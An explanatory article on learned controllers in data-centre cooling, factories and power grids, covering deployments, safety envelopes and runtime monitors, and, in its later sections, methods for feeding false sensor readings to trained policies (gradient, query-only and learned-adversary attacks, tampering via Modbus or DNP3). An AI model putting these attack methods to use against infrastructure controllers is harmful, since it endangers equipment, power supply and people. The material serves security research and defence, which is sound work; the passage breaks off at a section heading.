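# Learned controllers in plants, buildings and power grids, and how they are secured

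## How a learned controller fits into a plant's control system

A learned controller is a program that sets physical equipment, such as chillers, fans, pumps or generators, and bases its decisions on data rather than on rules written by an engineer. Some learned controllers are neural networks trained by trial and error. Others repeatedly solve an optimisation problem over a model fitted to measurements of the plant. Both kinds already run cooling in production data centres, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), and engineers have tried them in commercial buildings, industrial processes and power networks. A learned controller is added to an existing control system of sensors, industrial computers with fixed programs, alarms, shutdown systems and control-room staff. How much damage a fault or an attacker can do through the controller depends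 heavily on the rest of that system.

### The feedback loop

A household thermostat is part of a simple control loop. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the temperature on the dial, and switches the heating on or off, which affects the next reading. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the industrial version. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller turns the measurement and a target value (the setpoint) into a command, and an actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) acts on the process. Operational technology, or OT, means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and drive physical processes.

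Many industrial loops use a finer rule than on and off, the proportional-integral-derivative or PID controller. If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the command is

K₁ × e + K₂ × (accumulated past e) + K₃ × (rate of change of e),

and an engineer tunes the three constants. A PID controller contains no model of the plant and makes no forecast. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) uses one as the baseline for its own predictive controller, on the ground that purely feedback-based control is common practice.

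### PLCs, supervisory systems and the Purdue levels

The computer that runs these loops is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), which repeatedly reads its inputs, runs fixed, human-written logic and writes its outputs. Supervisory systems send the PLCs setpoints and collect their data. A single site, such as a refinery or power station, typically has a distributed control system. Pipelines and electricity networks, whose equipment is far apart, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls remote stations every few seconds or every minute. Buildings have building automation systems for heating, ventilation, lighting and doors.

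Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical process up to the business network. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use the model in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where artificial intelligence already appears or could appear.

| Purdue level | What it holds | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
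| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the archive of plant data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow, analysis of exported plant data |

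Most of these uses only inform people, but a learned controller can set equipment directly. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

A learned controller that issues setpoints does supervisory work, at Level 2 or 3, but it may run on hardware elsewhere, such as in a company's cloud. NIST recommends firewall rules that stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 and 0, so a controller hosted at Level 4 needs an intermediary inside the plant to pass on its commands. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI system no persistent access back in. This works well for a maintenance forecast, but a controller has to send setpoints back, which creates a return path that the plant must also defend.

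### Choosing setpoints or moving actuators

Control loops are often nested, so that the output of a slow loop becomes the setpoint of a faster one. A learned controller can serve as either loop. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that worked mainly as the slow loop in the chiller plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and issued 12 values, some of which were setpoints, such as chilled-water temperature, and others on-off commands. Each chiller's own loop then adjusted the chiller to meet its setpoint. By contrast, the controller in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic and colleagues, 2018) regulated server floors by adjusting fan speeds and water flow in the air-handling units.

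A learned controller can either give a setpoint to a conventional local loop or move the actuator itself. If it gives a setpoint, the local loop still handles everything that happens within seconds, though it will follow a bad setpoint as accurately as a good one. A learned controller that moves the actuator itself has no inner loop to smooth its mistakes, and it must run as fast as the process requires. According to NIST, control loop cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

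### An invented data hall

An invented data hall will serve for the calculations from here on. It has a single temperature, a single heat load and a single cooling command, and each minute its temperature changes by

0.1 × (heat load − cooling command) °C.

The servers give off 10 units of heat. The cooling command can take any value from 0 to 14 units, and a PLC drives the fans and valves that deliver the cooling. The normal temperature is 26 °C and the limit is 32 °C. Unlike real halls, the invented hall has no hot spots, no delay between a command and its effect, and a heat load that does not change with the computing.

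At 26 °C, a command of 10 units balances the load and the temperature stays constant. Suppose the hall has drifted up to 26.2 °C. In a normal step, the controller reads this temperature and commands 12 units. Over the next minute the temperature changes by 0.1 × (10 − 12) = −0.2 °C, which brings it back to 26.0 °C, and the next command is 10 units again.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a training program tries commands, scores the results and adjusts the controller towards higher scores. The state s is the plant's condition at one moment, in practice a list of measurements. For the invented hall, it is just the temperature. The action a is the command. The reward r is a number that scores each step. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the chiller plant's energy use over five minutes, so that lower consumption earned a higher reward. The policy π is the function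 that maps a state to an action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network.

Training looks for the policy with the largest expected return, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write as a discounted sum:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything random, such as weather and load. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

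The value function V(s) is this same sum for a plant that starts in state s and follows the policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller first issues command a in state s and then follows the policy. One common training method estimates Q from recorded steps, changes the policy to pick the command with the highest Q in each state, and repeats. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the network's weights in the direction that increases J. The recorded steps can come from a simulator, the plant itself or old operating logs.

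The formula for J does not include the 32 °C limit. A temperature limit enters only if the designer writes a penalty into the reward or adds an explicit constraint, and Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model. Luo and colleagues added constraints and found that some were much more reliable than others. Limits on commands always hold because the program can discard any command outside the range, but limits on measurements hold only if the plant's response is predicted correctly. In the invented hall, the program can guarantee that the command never exceeds 14, but keeping the temperature under 32 °C depends on a correct forecast.

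### Model-predictive control

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) separates controllers by what produces the command: model-free ones map measurements straight to it, and model-based ones go through a model of the plant's dynamics. Model-predictive control (MPC) belongs to the model-based group. At every step it solves an optimisation problem over the next n steps:

minimise c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

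subject to sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ) and g(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ 0 for each step k,

with s₀ set to the latest measured state. The function c is the cost, for example energy plus a penalty for discomfort. The plant model f predicts the next state from the present state and command. The constraints g hold the limits on temperatures, flows and commands, and n is the horizon.

The solution is a sequence of commands, but the controller sends only the first. It then measures the plant and solves the problem again from the new state. Each new measurement corrects the starting point, which keeps a disturbance or a small modelling error from accumulating. *Cybersecurity Challenges in Distributed Control* (Ehsan, 2021) describes the same procedure for electricity grids.

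The invented hall is at 26.2 °C, and the controller plans two minutes ahead. It adds up a penalty equal to the squared distance from 26 °C at the end of each minute. Commanding 12 and then 10 gives 26.0 °C both times, for a penalty of zero. Holding at 10 leaves the hall at 26.2 °C, for a penalty of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Commanding 14 and then 10 overshoots to 25.8 °C, also for a penalty of 0.08. The controller therefore sends 12, discards the planned 10, and plans again a minute later. A well-trained policy could produce the same 12 without searching, because the optimisation took place during training.

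MPC's main attraction for safety is that the limits are constraints in the problem it solves. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantee is relative to the model. In a small demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, a simulated car on uneven ground broke the speed limit when its MPC controller treated the average prediction of its learned terrain model as exact. Adding a safety margin of two standard deviations of the predicted speed reduced the violations but worsened performance on the control objective.

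The planning horizon also matters, because a plant can be within every limit now and still be certain to break one later. If the load in the invented hall rose to 16 units, the temperature would climb by 0.2 °C a minute even with full cooling. A hall at 31 °C would then reach its limit in five minutes whatever the controller did. Designers therefore often require the plan to end in a state from which safe commands still exist.

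An MPC controller counts as learned if f, or part of it, comes from data, and as conventional if engineers derive f from the physics of the equipment and leave it fixed. Lazic and colleagues, for example, started with little or no prior knowledge and fitted a linear model to the results of safe, random changes to the cooling. Many designs keep a physical model and learn only a correction to it. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, proposed running two models side by side. A learned model finds the commands that perform best, and a rougher model with known error bounds checks that those commands are safe. The line between learned and conventional controllers is not sharp, because control engineers fitted models to data long before anyone called it machine learning, and Reiter and colleagues note that MPC that updates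 its model during operation is often considered a form of reinforcement learning. For security, the useful test is whether someone could change the controller's commands by changing the data used to fit its model.

### The layers around the controller

In a well-protected plant, a learned decision has several other layers beneath and around it.

1. The learned controller proposes a setpoint or an actuator command.
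2. Local control logic, in PLCs or a building management system, carries the command out through its own loops. It often also holds the fallback controller, a simpler and better-verified program that takes over when operators or a monitor switch the learned one off.
3. The safety envelope is a set of limits on plant states and commands, enforced outside the learned controller. The building management system in Luo and colleagues checked each proposed action and could alter it before it reached the equipment. Runtime assurance is the name for a monitor that does such checking throughout operation and corrects or replaces commands when safety requires.
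4. A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold. NIST associates these systems with chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a data hall may well lack one.
5. Operators watch the process, respond to alarms and can take manual control.

The logical order of the layers need not match how they are wired. In the chiller plants described by Luo and colleagues, the ordinary control program and the safety checks were both part of the building management system, so an intruder with full control of that system could have defeated both at once. Counting layers therefore overstates the protection wherever two of them share a computer, a sensor or a password.

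Harm can reach the equipment by three routes. First, an attacker or a broken sensor can supply false inputs. These include observation perturbations, which are usually small changes to the readings, chosen to change the command. Second, someone can corrupt the training or the configuration by planting a backdoor (behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears) or altering an MPC controller's model, cost function or limits. Third, a within-envelope attack does damage through commands that the safety envelope permits.

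## What deployed learned controllers do and how well they work

Most public evidence on closed-loop learned controllers, which send commands to equipment without a person approving each one, comes from cooling. Google announced such a system for its data centres in 2018, Meta began a pilot in 2021, and a commercial data centre in China ran one for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. There are only a few documented cases in industrial plants, and power grid operators use machine learning mainly for forecasts and advice.

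### Google's data centres

Google's first system made recommendations, which human operators vetted and carried out. Google (2016) reported that this use of machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent. The figure is therefore not a result for automatic control. It remains the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), although Lazic and colleagues criticised it for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

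The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the program could achieve similar savings without their involvement. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, a program in Google's cloud read thousands of sensors in the cooling system. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of commands would affect energy use and temperature. From the combinations that met a set of safety constraints, the program picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it and carried it out.

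Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms:

1. The program estimates its confidence in every candidate command and drops those with low confidence.
2. Two layers of verification check each command, first against a list of constraints that the operators wrote, then against the local control system's own constraints.
3. The cloud program and the site stay in constant communication.
4. Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
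5. If a violation occurs, the system fails over automatically to a neutral state.
6. The transfer is gradual, to prevent sudden changes to the equipment.
7. Conventional rules on site take over whenever AI control ends.
8. Operators can override the program at any time.

The local check, the backup rules and the operators' override do not depend on the cloud program, so they should still work if that program fails or an intruder takes it over. The confidence estimate lacks this protection because the program itself produces it. Gamble and Gao presented all eight measures as means of safety and reliability, and reported no trial that involved tampering with the sensors or the networks.

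They also kept the program within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting that this would reduce the savings. The energy needed per unit of cooling was still 12 percent below the historical baseline at launch and around 30 percent below it nine months later. Over the same months, the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credited the extra data for the gain. A comparison with past performance cannot confirm that, since weather, load and equipment may also have changed.

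Some of the savings came from tactics that surprised the staff. In winter, for example, the program produced colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the building. Such tactics make supervision harder, because an operator cannot tell at a glance whether an unusual command is saving energy or is a fault.

### BCOOLER, step by step

Google and DeepMind later tried the approach in other companies' buildings. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a building-equipment company, to test a controller called BCOOLER in the two chiller plants described earlier. Those plants normally follow a Sequence of Operations, which is a set of hand-written rules for switching equipment on and off and choosing setpoints. During the trials, BCOOLER made these choices instead, with about a minute for each decision.

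1. The program reads 50 measurements, which the engineers selected from 176, and lists possible values for its 12 outputs. These include chilled-water temperatures between 40 and 52 °F, the flow of the condenser pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. Most of the values it tries lie close to the current settings.
2. It removes combinations that break a limit on commands. A coarse grid would contain about 10 million combinations without those limits. With them, about 100,000 remain.
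3. Ten neural networks predict the result of each remaining candidate: the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measurements will reach. The networks share a design but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so the spread of their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty.
4. For a measurement with an upper limit u, the program keeps a candidate only if μ + σ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation.
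5. In 95 percent of decisions it sends the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding one standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5 percent it explores, drawing at random from the remaining candidates in a way that favours low predicted energy and high uncertainty.

Each day the networks train again on all the data collected so far.

The plants had 59 limits on commands, which BCOOLER could guarantee, and 24 on measurements, which depended on its predictions.

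The invented hall shows how such a prediction can fail. Suppose the hall is at 31.5 °C with a heat load of 10 units, and a controller of this kind is choosing between cooling commands of 6 and 8 units. It predicts temperatures of 31.9 and 31.7 °C a minute later. Adding the standard deviation of 0.2 °C gives 32.1 and 31.9 °C. The limit is 32 °C, so the controller rejects 6 and sends 8. But suppose the load has just jumped to 14 units, a level absent from all the networks' training data. The temperature then rises by 0.1 × (14 − 8) = 0.6 °C, to 32.1 °C, which is over the limit. The uncertainty margin does not prevent this, because ten networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong.

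In the trials, BCOOLER stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the hand-written rules did. The engineers allowed small violations, and some limits were so tight that the rules exceeded them too. Facility managers had never had to specify their limits so exactly. Some limits conflicted, which left no permitted command, and BCOOLER then returned control to the rules. It did the same if a violation exceeded a set tolerance, and a person had to flip a switch before it could resume.

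The old operating logs were poor training data. The rule-based controller had often repeated the same commands, so the first networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions barely depended on the commands. A standard accuracy score did not reveal this problem. The engineers found it by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew of the equipment. They fixed it partly by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. Exploration and daily retraining were therefore central to the design, although both make a controller harder to certify.

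BCOOLER also learned to correct for faulty sensors. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the main sensor at 45 °F and saved energy. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have made the water 2 °F too warm until the networks adjusted to the change.

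BCOOLER saved 9 and 13 percent of energy at the two sites compared with the rules. The two ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. Trane had also tuned the rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity. BCOOLER still relied on hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

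### Reinforcement learning or predictive control

Luo and colleagues called BCOOLER's core algorithm "similar" to the one that cools Google's data centres, which is the best public evidence of how the 2018 system works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. Gamble and Gao never used the term "reinforcement learning", and their description of the system fits either method.

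The labels "MPC" and "reinforcement learning" are used loosely. Google has also used MPC on its server floors, in a controller by Lazic and colleagues. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that it cut costs by 17.9 percent. Yet *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) covers this controller in its chapter on energy uses of reinforcement learning. BCOOLER is also a borderline case. Like MPC, it searches for the best command at every step, but it has no model to simulate the plant forward in time and doesn't plan later commands.

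The label makes little difference to safety, because both methods choose commands using a prediction fitted to plant data. If that prediction is wrong, either method can rank a harmful command as the best one.

### Server rooms in China and at Meta

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on existing logs without trying out commands on the plant. Their logs covered 20 months in one server room and 15 in another, at a commercial data centre that hosts a large video-sharing website. Training favoured commands with a high estimated return and penalised those far from what the logs contained. It also used a model of the room's heat flows, and this model had to give consistent results when run forwards and backwards in time.

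The finished policy directly set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit every five minutes, which meant 22 commands in a room with 11 units. The data centre's operator at first allowed it to control only four units per room, then six, and finally all of them. The software averaged each command with the previous four, so a sudden change in the policy's output took 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full. Averaging smooths out erratic commands but slows the response to a rapid rise in temperature.

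Between January and December 2024 the policy ran for more than 2,000 hours, and Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limit. This is a record of what happened rather than a guarantee. In training, the limit on the cold-aisle temperature T was a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25)),

which is 0.3 at 24 °C, 0.7 at the 25 °C limit and 2.1 at 27 °C. The penalty discourages high temperatures without ruling them out. Nor is 2,000 hours very long for a safety record. If violations came at random at a constant rate, a run of that length without one would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a violation every 28 days.

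The reported saving of 14 to 21 percent covers only the air-cooling units, not the chillers that supply their cold water. In the best case, the units' energy use fell from 4.32 to 3.40 percent of the servers' energy use, a saving of just under 1 percent of the servers' energy. That case compares 24 hours of the learned policy in November with a few hours of PID control in May. Two consecutive 14-day runs in summer are a fairer test, and in those the policy also used less energy than PID control at every level of server load. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, which could shift work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the chilled-water pumps or the water temperature, but they did not report the chillers' energy use.

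Not every offline method did as well. On a small test installation with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C, two of the rival learning methods saved energy but controlled temperature poorly. Zhan and colleagues did not try them in a production room, where the data centre's operator would hardly have accepted such a trial.

Meta trained its policy in a simulator instead. The simulator calculates temperatures, pressures and energy use from the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Starting from real past conditions, the training algorithm tries different commands in the simulator and fits the policy to those that score best. Engineers can include conditions that have never occurred at the site and prepare a policy for a new building that has no logs.

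Since 2021, Meta's policy has directly set how much air the supply fans deliver in a pilot region, while conventional loops still control temperature and humidity. Meta reports average savings of 20 percent in fan energy and 4 percent in water, and says temperatures stayed within specification. By September 2024 it was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

### Comparing the savings

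Uptime Institute warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. For example, the percentages for the four systems each refer to different equipment and a different baseline.

| Controller | What it sets | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 (Gamble and Gao) | Cooling system as a whole | 12 rising to about 30% of energy per unit of cooling | Past performance |
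| BCOOLER (Luo and colleagues) | Chiller-plant setpoints and switches | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Tuned rules on alternate days |
| Server rooms in China (Zhan and colleagues) | Fans and valves of air-cooling units | 14 to 21% of air-unit energy, relative to server energy | PID control on other days |
| Meta | Supply airflow | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | Existing airflow setpoint |

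BCOOLER's energy figures are the lowest and come from the strongest comparison. All the results come from the companies or teams that built the controllers. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a September review, concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### A policy that did worse on the real plant

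Meta's results show that a policy trained in a simulator can work on real equipment. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analysed a case in which the transfer went badly, in the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two gas engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes the policy chose one of three settings for each of the four, while a PLC continued to run the pumps, valves and local temperature loops.

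| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, policy | Real plant, rules | Real plant, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run time of the gas engines (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

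In simulation, the policy beat the hand-written rules on everything except wear. On the real plant, it kept only a slight advantage in emissions, and its shortfall in supply temperature was three times that of the rules. The plant tests lasted just three days and started from different conditions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The simulator had been calibrated on plant data, and in a two-day check its totals for electricity and gas were within 6 and 5 percent of the measured values, respectively. But several calibrated parameters had ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggested that the model still did not match the plant. Errors that are small in an energy total can evidently matter a good deal to a policy closely adapted to the simulator. Meta's task was easier in one respect, since its policy sets a single airflow and has no heat store to manage.

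The factory also had a fallback. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, the PLC switched back to the rules until the temperature returned to that range. These limits protected the equipment, but the supply target at the top of the tank was 70 °C, so the water could run several degrees too cold without triggering the fallback.

### Process plants and power grids

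Learned control of this kind is still unusual in industry. Lademann and colleagues found very few studies that had tried reinforcement learning on a real industrial energy system, and most of the work they reviewed was done only in simulation. There is one well-known case in chemical production. In March 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that a reinforcement-learning program had controlled distillation at a JSR plant for 35 days. A year later Yokogawa and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, announced that the plant had adopted the program permanently. Both announcements came from companies with an interest in the product.

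Power grids are further behind in deploying learned controllers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that learning on real systems is rare and occurs mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Grid applications rely mostly on simulation, because a bad command could endanger the power supply. A generator's output or a battery's charging rate is easy to limit because the controller sets it directly, but keeping voltages, line flows and frequency within bounds is much harder because they depend on how the whole network responds.

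Grid operators are correspondingly cautious in their own use of machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses at the Texas grid operator, which manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load. One tool forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. For real-time operation, ERCOT describes systems that give its staff information and recommendations. This is consistent with the view of NERC, the North American reliability organisation, that human operators should keep the final decision.

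An advisory model can still affect the grid, since an operator who trusts a wrong forecast may schedule too little generation. But a person stands between the model and the equipment, which is not the case with the cooling controllers. ERCOT sees potential for AI-driven automation to improve real-time control, so grid models may not always have a person in between.

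## False sensor readings that mislead a trained policy

A trained policy can issue a harmful command if its sensor readings are wrong, even when its software works as designed. An attacker who alters those readings doesn't have to touch the policy or the equipment and, unlike someone planting a backdoor, needs no access to training. Researchers have tried such attacks on learned controllers for power grids, voltage regulation and building batteries. All the experiments below ran in simulation. False readings chosen to mislead a policy did much more harm than random errors of the same size in the studies that compared them.

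### The attacker's problem

The plant responds to its real state, but the policy responds to its readings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this difference into a formal problem. Let sₜ be the true readings at step t and δₜ the changes the attacker adds to them. The attacker chooses the changes to

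minimise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ) and |δₜ| ≤ ε for every reading.

The sum is the expected return that the policy was trained to maximize. The bound ε keeps each change small enough to look plausible. Researchers usually rescale the readings first. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 lets each reading be wrong by up to 5 percent of its range, or 2 °C for an outdoor thermometer with a 40 °C range.

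Small changes to sensor readings can have a large combined effect because a policy takes in many readings. Suppose a command depends equally on 50 readings, the number BCOOLER used. Fifty changes of size ε that all push the command the same way have 50 times the effect of one. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical effect is only about 7 times that of one (the square root of 50). A neural network is more complicated than a sum, but it often behaves much like one when its inputs change only slightly.

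A gradient attack uses the network's weights to calculate how the output would respond to a slight change in each reading, and therefore which readings to raise and which to lower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the readings in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each and keeping the total change within ε. Both methods need a copy of the policy, which researchers call white-box access.

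A query-only attack estimates the same directions by giving the policy slightly different readings and comparing its commands. An attacker who cannot query the policy may still be able to train a stand-in network on recorded readings and commands, then attack the stand-in. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that requires even less: the live readings and recordings of the task done safely, possibly by a different controller.

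An attacker can use any of these methods for a targeted attack, which steers the policy towards a particular command or plant state, such as an overloaded power line. Targeted attacks can require much larger changes to the sensor readings than attacks meant only to cause some wrong command.

The attacker must also be able to alter the readings before they reach the policy. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) point out in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an intruder on the local network can tamper with two protocols used in energy systems, Modbus and DNP3. In buildings, room sensors are often unguarded, and Tian, Sun and Qiao (2023) note in *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* that covering one with insulation is enough to falsify its readings. The attack matters most where readings are less well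 protected than commands, because an intruder who can already send commands to the equipment has little reason to falsify readings, except to make the damage look like the controller's mistake.

### A false reading in the data hall

Suppose the invented data hall has a proportional controller, which commands

10 + 2 × (reading − 26) units of cooling.

The hall is at 26 °C, but the sensor reads 25 °C, so the controller cuts its command from 10 units to 8. The hall warms by 0.2 °C in the first minute, then more slowly, and settles at 27 °C, which is too warm by the same 1 °C as the sensor error. At that temperature the sensor reads 26 °C and the command is back at 10 units.

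Suppose a trained policy replaces this controller and runs cooling in two stages, the first of 9 units and the second of 5. It runs both stages when the reading is 26 °C or higher, and only the first when it is lower. If the hall is at 26.1 °C but the sensor reads 25.9 °C, the policy turns off the second stage, and cooling falls from 14 units to 9. The same error would change the proportional controller's command by only 0.4 units. A constant error still does limited harm. If the sensor always reads 1 °C too low, the second stage comes on at 27 °C instead of 26 °C, and the hall is again about 1 °C too warm.

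A second input can remove this protection. Suppose the policy also reads the heat load, and runs only the first stage whenever that reading is 9 units or less, whatever the temperature. This would have worked well in training, because 9 units of cooling are enough for such a load. But if the load is really 10 units and its sensor reads 9, the hall warms by 0.1 °C a minute and reaches its 32 °C limit in an hour. The temperature sensor is correct throughout, but the policy never learned to use it when the load reading is low.

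### Why errors build up

A controller's mistake changes the plant, so the next decision starts from a worse state, and the attacker can choose the next false reading to suit that state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding as a recurring difference from ordinary supervised learning. When an image classifier mislabels one picture, for example, the next picture is unaffected. Feedback can stop the compounding, as the first two cases in the data hall show, but only if the policy acts on a reading that reveals the problem.

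Zhang and colleagues put a limit on the total damage. Their result covers policies that choose commands at random with certain probabilities. Let D be the largest shift in those probabilities that false readings within the bound can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R be the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. Then

loss of return ≤ 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D.

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 182 × R × D. The return can't fall by more than 20 × R at that discount factor, so the formula is informative only when D is below about 0.11. With γ = 0.99, D must be below about 0.01. A policy that always issues the same command for the same readings has D = 1 as soon as any false reading changes its command. The limit is therefore too loose to certify most controllers, but it shows that the possible damage grows quickly as later rewards count for more.

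False sensor readings can mislead a policy even when it doesn't use a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) calculated the exact best policy for a small grid of squares. An attacker who could shift the agent's reported position by one square still repeatedly led it into a trap. A policy that also used past readings performed better.

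The same work introduced a stronger attack. Because the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it and the plant as a single environment and train an opposing policy there by reinforcement learning, with the sign of the reward reversed. In two simulated walking tasks, the learned attacker made the robot walk backwards, whereas an earlier attack had made it stop. The attacker does not need the policy's weights but does need a great many trial runs, which for a real plant would probably require a simulator and a copy of the policy.

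### Chosen errors and random errors on a power grid

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, compared the effects of deliberately chosen and random errors in sensor readings on two grid tasks. In the first task, three controllers were tested on setting generators and storage to keep voltages and line flows within limits. Two were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and the other with A2C. The third used model predictive control (MPC) with an approximate physical model of the grid. The attacker could query the controllers but not inspect them, and changed the readings by up to 5 percent. The table gives the average reward over 200 tests on a standard 39-bus grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators and loads connect). Values closer to zero are better.

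| Controller | True readings | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

PPO did better with random errors than with none, so a difference of about one point means little here. The two learned policies lost much more than that under deliberately chosen errors. In a targeted attack on a smaller grid, false readings caused the PPO policy to charge a battery at peak demand, and one line was overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours.

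The second task was to reconfigure the grid by switching lines and splitting buses. The policy's average reward fell from 202 to 169 with random errors and to 42 with deliberately chosen errors. Chen and colleagues noticed that the policy rated its top few options almost equally, which made it easy to change its choice from one to another.

MPC did well in this comparison, but false readings can mislead it too. Tian and colleagues simulated a building whose MPC controller adjusts the air flow so that power consumption follows a schedule from the grid operator. False temperature readings raised the typical gap between schedule and consumption from 0.92 to 9.76 kW. The readings broke none of the relevant rules in a widely used fault-detection set, and the rooms stayed comfortable, so neither the alarms nor the occupants would have revealed the attack. A more cautious MPC controller, which planned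 for the worst errors within a plausible range, cut the gap to 2.64 kW. This attacker knew the controller's model, whereas the attacker in Chen and colleagues' study could only send queries, so the two results don't show how much safer MPC is than a learned policy.

### Reversing a battery's decisions

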